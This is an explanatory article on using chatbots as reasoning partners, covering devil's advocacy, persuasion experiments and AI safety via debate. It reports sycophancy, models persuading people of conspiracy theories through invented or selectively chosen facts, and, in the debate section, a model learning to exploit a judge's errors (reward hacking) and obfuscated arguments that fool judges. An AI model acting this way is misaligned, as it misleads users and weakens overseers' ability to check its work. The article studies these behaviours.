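# Using language models as reasoning partners in decisions: generating arguments and detecting errors

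## What it means to use a language model as a reasoning partner

A language model is a computer system, trained on a very large body of text, that produces text in reply to a request. A chatbot is a language model that people can converse with; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. People use chatbots to write emails and software, and also to help with decisions, such as whether to sign a lease, how to answer an opponent's motion, or which supplier to drop. A model serves as a reasoning partner when a person consults it during a decision but still makes the choice and is responsible for it.

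Using a language model as a reasoning partner differs from automation because the person still makes the decision. A loan officer who asks a chatbot to find flaws in her reasons for refusing a loan, reads the reply and then decides is using a reasoning partner, whereas a bank whose software refuses applications by itself has automated the decision. The chatbot improves her decision only if it contributes something she lacked and she can tell its good contributions from its bad ones.

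### How a model can argue for either side

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next, selects one, adds it and repeats. The text it learned from includes prosecution and defence briefs, sales pitches and scathing reviews. It can therefore write in the style of a case for or against a merger, depending on which the user requests. Current chatbots can also search the web, run calculations and work through a problem at length before replying. These abilities have made them much more accurate, but a user who asks for one side of an argument usually still gets only that side.

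*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 3,996 Americans, on how well language models persuade people. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, then discussed it with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. With the standard version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, belief on a 100-point scale rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, moved people by 16 to 25 points in the direction they were instructed to argue.

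GPT-5.2 was the exception. It mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points even among people whose model had instructions to raise it. Developers can evidently limit a model's ability to persuade people of plainly false claims. The models in the experiment also had permission to invent evidence, which few ordinary users give. But a decision about a merger or a lease usually has reasonable arguments on both sides, and a model can argue either side without stating anything false.

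A further stage of training shapes the model's manner. Developers show people two replies to the same request and record which one they prefer. They then fit a scoring model to these choices, typically so that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B equals 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the scores of the two replies. Finally, they adjust the language model to write replies that score higher. Developers now also use other signals, such as problems with checkable answers, but the ratings still affect the model's tone, which tends to be courteous, tidy and confident. Raters notice those qualities at a glance, but need knowledge and time to notice that a reply has left out the decisive consideration.

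Raters may also reward agreement. In the first two experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants rated the model's arguments as stronger, and the model as less adversarial, when it argued for the theory they half believed. Their pooled analysis of all four experiments suggests the opposite, so this preference is uncertain. Where raters prefer agreement, training on their choices would push a model towards sycophancy, the tendency to favour what the user appears to believe or want over accuracy.

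### Answering, arguing and checking

A clinic manager who is considering opening on Saturdays could use a language model to get an answer, generate arguments or check her reasoning. She could ask whether to open and receive a recommendation. If she already leans towards opening, she could ask for the strongest case against it. She could also paste in her revenue forecast and ask what is wrong with it. The model might point out that some Saturday patients would otherwise have come on a weekday, so she has counted existing income as new.

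She has reason to treat the three replies differently. An answer gives the model's conclusion, which she can accept or reject. An argument is one-sided because she asked for only one side, so its persuasiveness is poor evidence about which side is right. A check can miss a real mistake or object to a sound step, and if it finds no errors, she may be tempted to stop looking for them.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a replay of *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* in which a model answered the judges' questions as counsel for the government. Its first reply to one question included arguments that the government's actual lawyer had developed only after a judge pressed him. But when a question contained a fabricated holding, the model treated the holding as real and reasoned from it.

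People in senior positions already use models in these ways. In August 2025, Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson said that he often turned to ChatGPT for a second opinion and asked whether his government should "think the complete opposite", as Thanh Danh (2025) reported in *AI in government?* Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes asks an AI tool before a hearing to identify weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument. Christopher Patterson, chief judge of a Florida circuit court, described using a tool to analyse the law in the parties' pleadings and assess whether it is good law. Both judges told Daniel Wu of The Washington Post (2026), in *Judges increasingly using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, that they do not rely on AI to decide how to rule. In business, management tasks made up 5% of conversations on Claude.ai in February 2026, up from 3% three months earlier,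 according to Anthropic's Economic Index report (2026), which gave preparing an investment memo as an example.

Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a survey of a random sample of 502 US federal judges, of whom 112 replied in December 2025. More than 60% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research, at 30%. Under 5% reported using AI to inform or make decisions, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. That figure probably understates the tools' influence, since a judge who asks for the weak points in a plaintiff's argument could easily count the request as research. Because fewer than a quarter of the sample replied, judges interested in AI may also be overrepresented.

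*Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) classifies the uses of language models more finely, sorting them into 17 roles after a review of 113 papers on decisions with a human in the loop. In such decisions, a person reviews or approves the machine's output before it takes effect. Several roles are forms of answering, including the "second opinion" and the "criteria applicator", which applies a guideline to a case. "Counterargument", "alternative perspectives" and "minority opinion" are forms of arguing. The roles closest to checking are the "knowledge checker", which confirms facts, and the "judge", which grades output, usually from another model. The remaining roles mostly support a decision indirectly, for example by labelling data or explaining another system's prediction.

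In practice, these roles overlap, and 48 of the 113 papers combined at least two. Models that argue have been studied much less than models that give answers. The review lists 19 papers in which a model explains its own prediction and only 8 in which it supplies a counterargument.

The choice of role can change a model's output even when the evidence stays the same. Chappidi and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 radiology reports and asked whether each showed a blood clot in the lung, framing the request in different ways. Accuracy ranged from 87% to 95% depending on the framing. In six cases, the model agreed with the doctor's stated opinion both when the request said the doctor thought there was a clot and when it said the doctor thought there wasn't. When asked to explain both verdicts on one report, the model cited the same small defect in an artery, once as indicative of a clot and once as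 possibly too slight for a definite diagnosis.

### Closed questions and open-ended advice

The radiology test had an answer key, because doctors' records established which patients had a clot. A closed question has one answer that an examiner can mark right or wrong. Most experiments use closed questions because they let a researcher count how often people follow a wrong answer and how often they reject a right one.

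Open-ended advice concerns a question with no answer key, such as whether a clinic should open on Saturdays or how a court should manage a difficult case. The reply can still get facts wrong, but it can also go wrong in what it leaves out, stresses or assumes, or in how it reasons.

Many real problems include both a question with one correct answer and a decision without one. A patient's breathlessness may have one correct diagnosis, which a later scan may settle. But one competent doctor might start treatment at once and another might order a further test, depending on the patient's bleeding risk, other illnesses and wishes. A model can name the disease correctly and then recommend a plan that ignores the patient's kidney function, and scoring only the diagnosis would count this as a success.

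Checking facts one at a time does not solve this. In one experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information when arguing for conspiracy theories. The share of plainly false claims in its arguments fell to 5.9%, from 22.8% without that instruction. Belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points on average, though much less than it did without the instruction. The model had selected suggestive facts and left out their context. A reader who looked up each statement would have found most of them sound.

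Omissions are even harder to catch, because there is no sentence to look up. Rodriguez described uploading the whole record of a hypothetical age discrimination case and asking for any statements that appear discriminatory. If the resulting list misses one, only someone who knows the record could notice.

### What users do with the output

For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic used its own models to classify 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, marking whether each contained any of 11 behaviours that it takes as signs of skilled use. About one conversation in eight produced a finished item such as a document or a program. Users gave more direction in those conversations than in others: they more often clarified their goal (by 14.7 percentage points) and specified a format (by 14.5). But they scrutinised the model's work less, and were less likely to check facts (by 3.7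 points), question the model's reasoning (by 3.1) or point out missing context (by 5.2).

A polished document may look finished, but Anthropic also offers other explanations. Some of these tasks, such as designing a screen layout, depend less on facts. The index also doesn't count checks that people make outside the chat, such as running the program, showing the draft to a colleague or looking up a figure in another window. The differences are correlations among people who already hold extended conversations with Claude, so they cannot show that a polished product causes people to become less careful.

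According to the same index, users told the model how they wanted it to behave in only 30% of conversations, for instance by asking it to push back on wrong assumptions. In the rest, they left the model in its default role.

Surveys can capture checks that chat records miss, but they rely on what people report. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they check at least sometimes, and 13% said "always". A quarter described comparing the output with other sources, and another 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know.

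*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least weekly. They gave 936 real examples from their jobs, 259 of which were classed as requests for advice. Participants reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples, but they had first read sample cases of what critical thinking might involve, which may have made them readier to recognise it. With other factors held constant, each extra point of confidence in the AI on a five-point scale was associated with roughly half the odds of reporting critical thinking (a coefficient of −0.69 in a logistic regression). Participants who were more confident in their own ability to do the task were more likely to report it. Some participants wanted to check the output but could not, and 58 described obstacles to doing so, such as not knowing the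 subject well enough.

Other surveys report very different rates of checking. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% of respondents said they verify chatbot responses some of the time, while *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than a third of users verify AI content. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in who was surveyed and how the questions were worded, since people who rarely check can still truthfully say that they do.

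None of these figures measures the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer notices and rejects. The catch rate is how often people check wrong outputs multiplied by how often those checks expose the error. If people checked three-quarters of wrong outputs and recognised the error in half of those, they would catch 37.5%. The surveys estimate neither quantity, because they record only how many people say they ever check, or in how many tasks they remember checking. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who check only what looks suspicious will check least where an error is well hidden.

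Users often don't open the references a language model gives them. In a user study reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), ChatGPT's users hovered over its references about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time, the highest engagement of any system in the study. Satisfaction was still high. Reading a source also doesn't guarantee that a user will catch an error. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who understood chatbots better did not verify more often, yet they gave more accurate answers when the chatbot was wrong. The paper suggests that they differed in how they evaluated the information in front of them.

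## Asking a model to argue against a favoured option

A manager who is inclined to change supplier can easily change a chatbot's default role by telling it to argue for keeping the current one. People who have settled on an option tend to notice the evidence that supports it, and a deliberate argument for the other side may show them what they missed. Psychologists and management researchers studied several ways of arranging such opposition decades before language models existed. A request to a chatbot reproduces some of these methods better than others.

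### Four ways to introduce opposition

The manager can also consider the opposite alone. She asks herself what would have to be true for the change to be a mistake, then looks for signs of it. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments on the technique, one on how people interpret new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Some participants received instructions to consider the opposite, while others read materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. The technique reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

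The same technique weakens anchoring, the pull of a number on later estimates. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts who listed arguments against a suggested value were less influenced by it. A supplier's low quotation could anchor the manager's idea of a fair price.

In devil's advocacy, the manager assigns someone to argue against the plan, whatever that person believes. The advocate does not have to propose an alternative. Dialectical inquiry requires a full rival plan based on opposing assumptions. If the manager assumes that her current supplier will never lower its price, the rival plan might be to renegotiate the contract on the assumption that the supplier will. The group then debates both plans and the assumptions behind them.

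Authentic dissent comes from a person who holds the opposing view, such as an engineer who has worked with the new supplier and regretted it. The manager can't assign it; she can only look for people who disagree and make it safe for them to say so.

Asking a chatbot for objections is closest to devil's advocacy, and asking it for a rival plan is closest to dialectical inquiry. Neither is quite the same as considering the opposite, because the user reads the reasons instead of producing them. The materials Lord and colleagues used suggest that reading reasons can help too. But the experts in the anchoring study wrote their own arguments, so the manager would do well to list her own reasons against the change before she reads the model's.

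Older experiments mostly favour structured opposition. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared groups that worked on business cases using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or consensus. The first two methods led to better recommendations than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their group's decision more readily. Schwenk (1990) pooled the laboratory comparisons and found that devil's advocacy produced better decisions than an expert's unchallenged recommendation, while the evidence for dialectical inquiry was less consistent.

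Assigned opposition also has a known weakness. In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that sincere dissenters stimulated more original thinking than people playing devil's advocate in any of three ways.

### Why a model might do the job better or worse

The first reason to use a model is that it can produce objections to a plan at any hour and answer every rebuttal, whereas a colleague will write one critique and perhaps a second. This is an advantage only if the later objections add something to the earlier ones.

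A second argument for using a model is that it has no job or friendships to protect when it disagrees. A colleague who attacks the manager's plan risks annoying her, and research suggests that playing devil's advocate can threaten a person's self-esteem and sense of belonging. However, sycophancy may make the model's objections too mild.

However, a model's objections don't come from conviction. When an engineer opposes a plan that her boss likes, her willingness to object is evidence that she has seen a problem. A model would have argued the other side on request, so its opposition is no evidence beyond the content of its arguments. It also has no stake in the result, whereas the engineer will have to fit the new parts, which gives her a reason to look for the flaw that matters most.

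The last premise is that a model's objections will be generic. A colleague knows that the firm's last change of supplier stopped production for a week, but a chatbot has only its training and what the user or connected files supply, so its objections may fit any company. The user can largely fix this, unlike the model's lack of conviction or stake.

Several experiments are relevant to these premises, but none of those described here compared a model with a person as devil's advocate. They can therefore show whether a model is better than having no advocate, but not whether it is better than a colleague.

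### A model as the group's critic

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked 120 small groups (350 people) to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member made a prediction and saw another from RiskComp, a statistical model. The group then discussed the case and decided by majority.

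The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few previous offences out of RiskComp's training data. On the cases used in the experiment, RiskComp was right about 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others. A good critic would therefore help groups reject RiskComp's incorrect advice without making them reject its correct advice.

Some groups had no critic. The others had one based on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, which argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the group's initial majority. In each case, the critic either offered three short objections at the start or took part throughout. The interactive version responded only when someone analysed the case in a way that agreed with the position it was meant to attack.

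Only the interactive critic of RiskComp significantly improved accuracy compared with having no critic. The gain was about 0.14 on a standardised scale (p = 0.047). This is weak evidence, because the researchers compared four kinds of critic with the control on three measures, and one result just under 0.05 could easily arise by chance. No critic significantly reduced the groups' reliance on RiskComp when it was wrong. The improvement came mainly from defendants like those in RiskComp's training data, rather than from the group on which RiskComp performed worst. Chiang and colleagues point out that they gave the critic only RiskComp's prediction. Details of RiskComp's training data might have led to better objections.

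Arguing against the majority had little effect. Chiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's arguments were not convincing enough to change the majority's mind, or that the challenge lowered members' confidence and made them less willing to talk. But the difference between challenging the majority and challenging the machine's advice fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064), and only 17 groups had an interactive critic that argued against the majority. It therefore remains unclear whether people accept criticism of a machine's advice more readily than criticism of their own views.

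The chat logs support the worry about generic objections. The critic kept raising considerations that the case files didn't cover, and groups responded with jokes or irritation. Its tirelessness didn't help, because it repeated itself until one participant wrote "Let the devil dance by its own". But the critic could be useful when it stuck to the file. For example, it reminded one group that a defendant was 21 and not a juvenile.

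Groups with RiskComp's interactive critic were the most accurate, yet their members rated their own performance lowest. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful, at 3.8 on a five-point scale against 4.4 in groups with no critic. The consensus groups in the 1986 study made worse recommendations, but their members were happier. How people feel about a discussion is evidently a poor measure of whether the opposition improved the decision.

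### Speaking up for a junior member

The claim that a model can disagree without social consequences matters most where disagreement is risky for people. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) put 48 people in South Korea into groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups chose an employee to promote and a firm to hire as a contractor. Instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bolder one, and the seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus. Each group held one discussion without AI and another in which GPT-4o posted a counterargument after about every eight messages.

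Satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.3 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale, and the juniors' ratings rose most, from 4.1 to 5.0. Psychological safety, the sense that one can speak up without being punished, did not change significantly. One junior was relieved not to be the only person with a different opinion. A senior found the AI useful for prompting thought but increasingly ignored it as the discussion went on.

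The larger study, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), covered 96 people in 24 groups. It appears to include the 12 groups from the earlier study, so it probably isn't an independent confirmation. The mean and spread of the juniors' psychological safety scores with AI counterarguments are identical in the two papers, and some of the interview remarks match almost word for word.

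Its new element was a private channel in the other 12 groups. The junior could send an objection to the AI, which paraphrased it and posted it as its own among its other counterarguments. Only the junior knew about this arrangement. The researchers expected it to make dissent safer, but it did the opposite:

| Juniors' average rating (out of 7) | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's objections |
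|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.5 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.8 | 4.9 | 2.9 |

Interviews suggest this happened because seniors gave the AI's words less weight than a person's, and juniors then watched the group dismiss their arguments. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The result fits the premise that an objection loses force when nobody appears to believe it, since the objections came from a group member and only their apparent source had changed. Other features of the design may also have contributed. Juniors had to wait for the AI's next turn, one complained that the paraphrase was too formal, and several found it tiring to follow two conversations at once. Only 12 juniors used the channel, so the size of the effect is also uncertain.

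Across all conditions, about 80% of decisions followed the seniors' preference. The tasks had no correct answers, so we can't tell from either paper whether that was good or bad. Lee and colleagues show that a model's counterarguments can make a junior member feel less isolated. But accuracy came with discomfort in Chiang and colleagues' experiment, so higher satisfaction should not count as evidence of better decisions.

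### Whether a model argues both sides equally well

A manager might try to avoid one-sidedness by asking a model for two briefs, one for changing supplier and one for staying. This works best if the model argues both sides equally well, but Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that it may not.

Four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, answered 300 questions without a right answer, mostly moral dilemmas. Each model answered each question five times, and its most frequent answer counted as its "belief", meaning only a stable preference for one answer. Removing every question on which rewording changed a model's answer left 145. The models then argued both sides of each remaining question against one another, and another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner.

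All four models won more often when they argued for the side they had already chosen. But when GPT-5-chat, an OpenAI model, compared individual arguments without knowing which side the arguing model preferred, it rated those against that model's preference as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief may produce more elaborate text, as lying sometimes does in people, but they question how far the comparison applies to machines.

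The judge's own leanings may also explain the wins. The judge usually chose the same side of a question whichever models were debating it, with agreement of 78% to 86% across formats. The researchers take this as a sign that its leanings were strong. If the debaters had similar leanings, which is plausible for models trained on similar text, the side they favoured would win more often even if its arguments were no better. The study also had no human judges, so it doesn't show that people would find the favoured side more convincing.

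Even so, the manager has reason not to treat the stronger brief as the verdict, because the model may have had more to say for one side due to its training, with little regard to the merits of the two suppliers. She could get a rough idea of its leaning by asking for a recommendation several times, in new conversations and changing the order of the options. If it nearly always recommends staying, a forceful brief for staying should carry less weight with her. Researchers have tested a more developed version of this approach in experiments where people judge two models arguing against each other.

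### Changing a mind without correcting it

Persuasive objections can also do harm if they sway people who were right as easily as people who were wrong. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, studied 130 people in Japan, 56 aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83. Participants considered two well-known moral dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one, they could pull a switch to divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead. In the other, they could stop it by pushing a man off a footbridge to his death.

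Each participant judged whether the sacrifice was appropriate, then watched a recording of ChatGPT (GPT-4o) arguing for the opposite answer. When they judged again, 32% switched sides on the first dilemma and 37% on the second.

The arguments always opposed the participant's first answer, so the same procedure could move one person from yes to no and another from no to yes. If either answer were correct, at least some of those changes would be mistakes. Costello and colleagues found a similar symmetry with conspiracy theories. A manager who changes her mind after reading a model's objections therefore can't take the change as evidence that she was wrong.

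But a new argument is sometimes a good reason to change one's mind. Tamura and colleagues say that the reversals were not necessarily harmful, and some of their results are consistent with people reconsidering sensibly. People were more likely to reverse their judgment if they had found the dilemma difficult or, on the switch dilemma, if they had been less confident in their first answer. General trust in AI did not predict reversals. More worryingly, older people who reversed their judgment on the footbridge dilemma scored lower on most tests of cognitive ability than those who did not, which may mean that they found it harder to defend their first answer.

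The experiment also can't show that AI caused the changes, because no participants received counterarguments from a person and none answered a second time without seeing a counterargument. The experimenter reminded participants of their answer before showing them the counterargument, which may have hinted that they should reconsider.

Disagreement can affect people even when they keep their original answer. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School in Canada, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. After a short conversation, participants predicted how much money the other person had given them and rated their confidence. They then saw an estimate labelled as an AI's, which the researchers had set above or below the participant's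 own.

Confidence fell after people saw the conflicting estimate, and it fell more among those who rejected the advice. The estimate was not based on any analysis of the conversation, so it gave them no real reason to doubt themselves. But the study had no group without advice, so part of the fall may have come from answering twice. The advice was also only a number, and a chatbot that gives reasons might affect confidence differently.

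Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the conflicting advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. The gap was smaller among participants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Objections are therefore probably most useful to people who already have some idea of when they are likely to be wrong.

A model's effect on a person's confidence depends on what it provides. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* that access to wrong AI answers nearly doubled people's confidence on difficult questions. A model that disagrees may at least reduce this false confidence, but lower confidence improves a decision only if it leads the person to check something.

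### What a useful objection looks like

Suppose the manager buys 60,000 plastic housings a year at €4.20 each. A new supplier has quoted €3.70 for a one-year contract, which would save €30,000. She is also annoyed because the current supplier delivered late twice last year.

A weak request would be "Play devil's advocate. What are the downsides of changing supplier?" The reply will probably mention disruption, uneven quality and the loss of a good working relationship. These risks are real, but they apply to almost any change of supplier, so the list wouldn't help her judge whether this one is a mistake. She could easily dismiss it and feel that she had tested her plan.

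A stronger request would supply the quotation, the current contract, last year's orders and delivery dates, and the reasons for the change. It might then read:

> Make the strongest case for keeping the current supplier, using these documents. For each objection to switching, name the assumption it challenges and a fact I can check. Tell me where to find that fact and what result should change the decision. Leave out objections that would apply to any change of supplier. If the documents lack information you need, tell me what is missing.

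This request avoids saying which option she prefers, which reduces the model's opportunity to favour her view. It also deals directly with the problem of generic objections. Useful replies might include the following:

| Objection | Fact to check | Result that would change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| The quotation does not mention the moulds needed to make the housings | The new supplier's written price for moulds | A price above €30,000, which would cancel the year's saving |
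| The new housings may fail inspection more often | The share of rejects in a trial batch | A reject rate more than about 4 percentage points higher, if each reject costs €12 |
| Her own firm may have caused the late deliveries by ordering late | Order dates, compared with the notice period in the contract | Both orders arrived after the deadline, which would remove one of her reasons for leaving |

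The second threshold is the saving divided by the cost of rejecting every housing, €30,000 ÷ (60,000 × €12), or about 4.2%. She should check this arithmetic and the €12 figure herself, because the model may have assumed a cost that isn't in her documents. In practice, she would also add the objections together, because moulds at €15,000 and a reject rate two points higher would each leave a saving, but together they would cancel almost all of it.

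An objection is useful when it names a checkable fact that would change the decision. Agreeing on the threshold before looking up the fact protects her against the problem in the trolley experiment, where people could respond only to how convincing the argument seemed. She can then set the objection aside if the moulds cost €8,000, but should reconsider the change if they cost €40,000, however well or badly the model phrased the objection.

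The test has limits, because some serious risks can't be checked in advance. For example, the new supplier might lose its main customer next spring and go bankrupt. The manager shouldn't discard such an objection or treat it as decisive. She should limit the risk, for instance by keeping a reserve of housings.

She could also ask for dialectical inquiry, in which the model gives a complete rival plan and the assumptions it depends on. The model might propose showing the current supplier the €3.70 quotation and asking for €3.85 with a penalty for late delivery. That plan would save €21,000 without new moulds or a trial batch. It assumes that the current supplier would rather lower its price than lose the order, and she can check that with one phone call.

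None of these requests will produce authentic dissent, but a model can help her look for it. She can ask it who in the firm would have to deal with the consequences if the new housings were poor, then speak to those people before telling them which supplier she prefers. The engineer who fits the housings may know of a problem that isn't in the documents she gave the model.

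## Judging between two opposing arguments

If a manager asks a chatbot for one brief in favour of changing supplier and another in favour of staying, she will probably get two good ones. They help her choose only if the better option tends to get the better brief, or if each brief exposes mistakes in the other.

### Why one good argument is weak evidence

A good argument is evidence for a conclusion only if such arguments turn up more often for true conclusions than for false ones. Bayes' rule expresses this in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

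> posterior odds = prior odds × P(good case if true) / P(good case if false)

Suppose the manager thinks the change is as likely to be right as wrong, so her prior odds are 1. Suppose also that a model can write a convincing case for 95% of right changes and 85% of wrong ones, which are invented rates. A convincing brief then multiplies her odds by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, and her confidence in the change rises from 50% to about 53%. If a human consultant could make a convincing case for the same 95% of right changes but only 20% of wrong ones, a convincing brief from the consultant would raise her confidence to 83%. The model's brief may be better written, but it is less informative because the model is so good at defending bad plans.

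This calculation covers only how convincing the brief is. If she reads in the brief that her current contract ends in March, and she confirms the date, that fact counts separately.

A second brief lets her compare the two arguments. If the right option gets the better brief in 65% of such pairs, knowing which brief is better raises her chance of choosing correctly from 50% to 65%. But if the difference comes from chance or the model's own bias, the better brief will favour the right option only half the time, which is no better than guessing. Two briefs written separately also don't correct each other's errors. If one omits the cost of new moulds, the other may not mention it either.

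In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, usually replying to each other, and a judge, who can be a person or another model, decides between them. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions the model before deciding. Consultancy resembles an ordinary conversation with a chatbot that has taken a side.

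### The argument for debate and its weak points

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through debate on questions too difficult for people to judge unaided. Its reasoning also applies to a person who reads two opposing cases before making a decision. In one of the paper's examples, one model recommends a holiday in Alaska and another recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A traveller who stopped reading after the objection would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason.

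Debate works only if the debaters look hard for each other's mistakes. In the 2018 proposal, training encourages this by rewarding a model only for winning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tried such training on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. A model trained without an opponent soon learned to exploit the judge's errors, but the judge remained reliable when a critic argued against the model's answers. They warn, however, that without limits on the players, the critic may learn to fool the judge instead.

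A user who asks an ordinary chatbot for two briefs can't assume that it will attack both options equally hard. The 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues suggests that the side the model already prefers may have an advantage. Asking for a brief on each side also means that one must be written for the worse option. Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid this, so their design lets both models support the same answer.

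The central premise is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A false claim has to fit with everything else the judge can find out, so an opponent can refute it by finding one contradiction. Irving and colleagues imagine two debaters describing a photograph that the judge can't see. One truthfully says that it shows a cat and points to the cat's green eye. The other, who has to argue that it shows a dog, says that the green spot is a blade of grass. The first replies that grass would continue above or below the spot, so the second has to make up another lie.

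Irving and colleagues describe this premise as an empirical question, and it could fail in some settings. A misleading claim may take one sentence to make and a paragraph to correct, which matters when both sides have the same word limit. A debater can also mislead by selecting true facts, as GPT-4o did when Costello and colleagues told it to promote conspiracy theories using accurate information. Debate has an advantage here because the opponent can supply the missing context, but only if it knows that context.

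The dispute must also end at a point that the judge can settle. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. Suppose one debater claims that there are 80,000 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them, but can ask for a separate figure for each half of the range. The two figures must add up to 80,000, so at least one is wrong, and the opponent points to a wrong one. The debaters then divide that half again. After about 20 divisions they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. In complexity theory, a judge limited to quick calculations can check answers only to problems in the class NP. With perfect play on both sides, debate would extend this to PSPACE, which researchers believe is much larger.

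*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes "obfuscated arguments", in which one of many steps is false but neither debater knows which. If the argument has 40 steps, an honest opponent who guesses has a 1 in 40 chance of finding the false one, and if the opponent fails, the judge may conclude that the argument is sound. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, did not find this to be a significant problem in their debates, but suggested watching for it on harder questions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, have since designed debate rules under which an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. Their proof depends on assumptions about the argument's stability, so it solves only part of the problem.

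Ordinary decisions raise a different difficulty, because refuting one point may not settle the argument. The case for changing supplier may rest on six moderate advantages, and five remain if one is refuted. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if that confidence is overstated. They also note that people often find arguments of this kind hard to judge.

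Finally, the judge has to choose the winner for the right reasons. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits what one already thinks. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested a related worry on 369 people, who read debates about which suspect in a detective story was guilty. In some debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. These tricks moved verdicts about nine percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. People were also more often right when the correct side spoke first. The researchers used only manipulations that had swayed at least one model judge, so the effect of rhetoric in ordinary debates may be smaller.

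### Whether people judge better after a debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments, which suggest that debate helps most when the debaters know something the judge does not. Michael and colleagues found that debate did better than consultancy when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges under similar conditions, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more. Kenton and colleagues reported in the same year that, without such hidden information, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

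The experiments that Carro and colleagues published in October 2026 included 507 people. The questions concerned 10 scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror images of natural molecules. Each participant chose between a true statement and a plausible false one. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research and concluded that such flights were not viable.

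Participants in the main debate experiment then read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy experiment, participants questioned a single copy, which argued for either the true or the false statement. Everyone then chose again.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
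| Right at first | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right at the end | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
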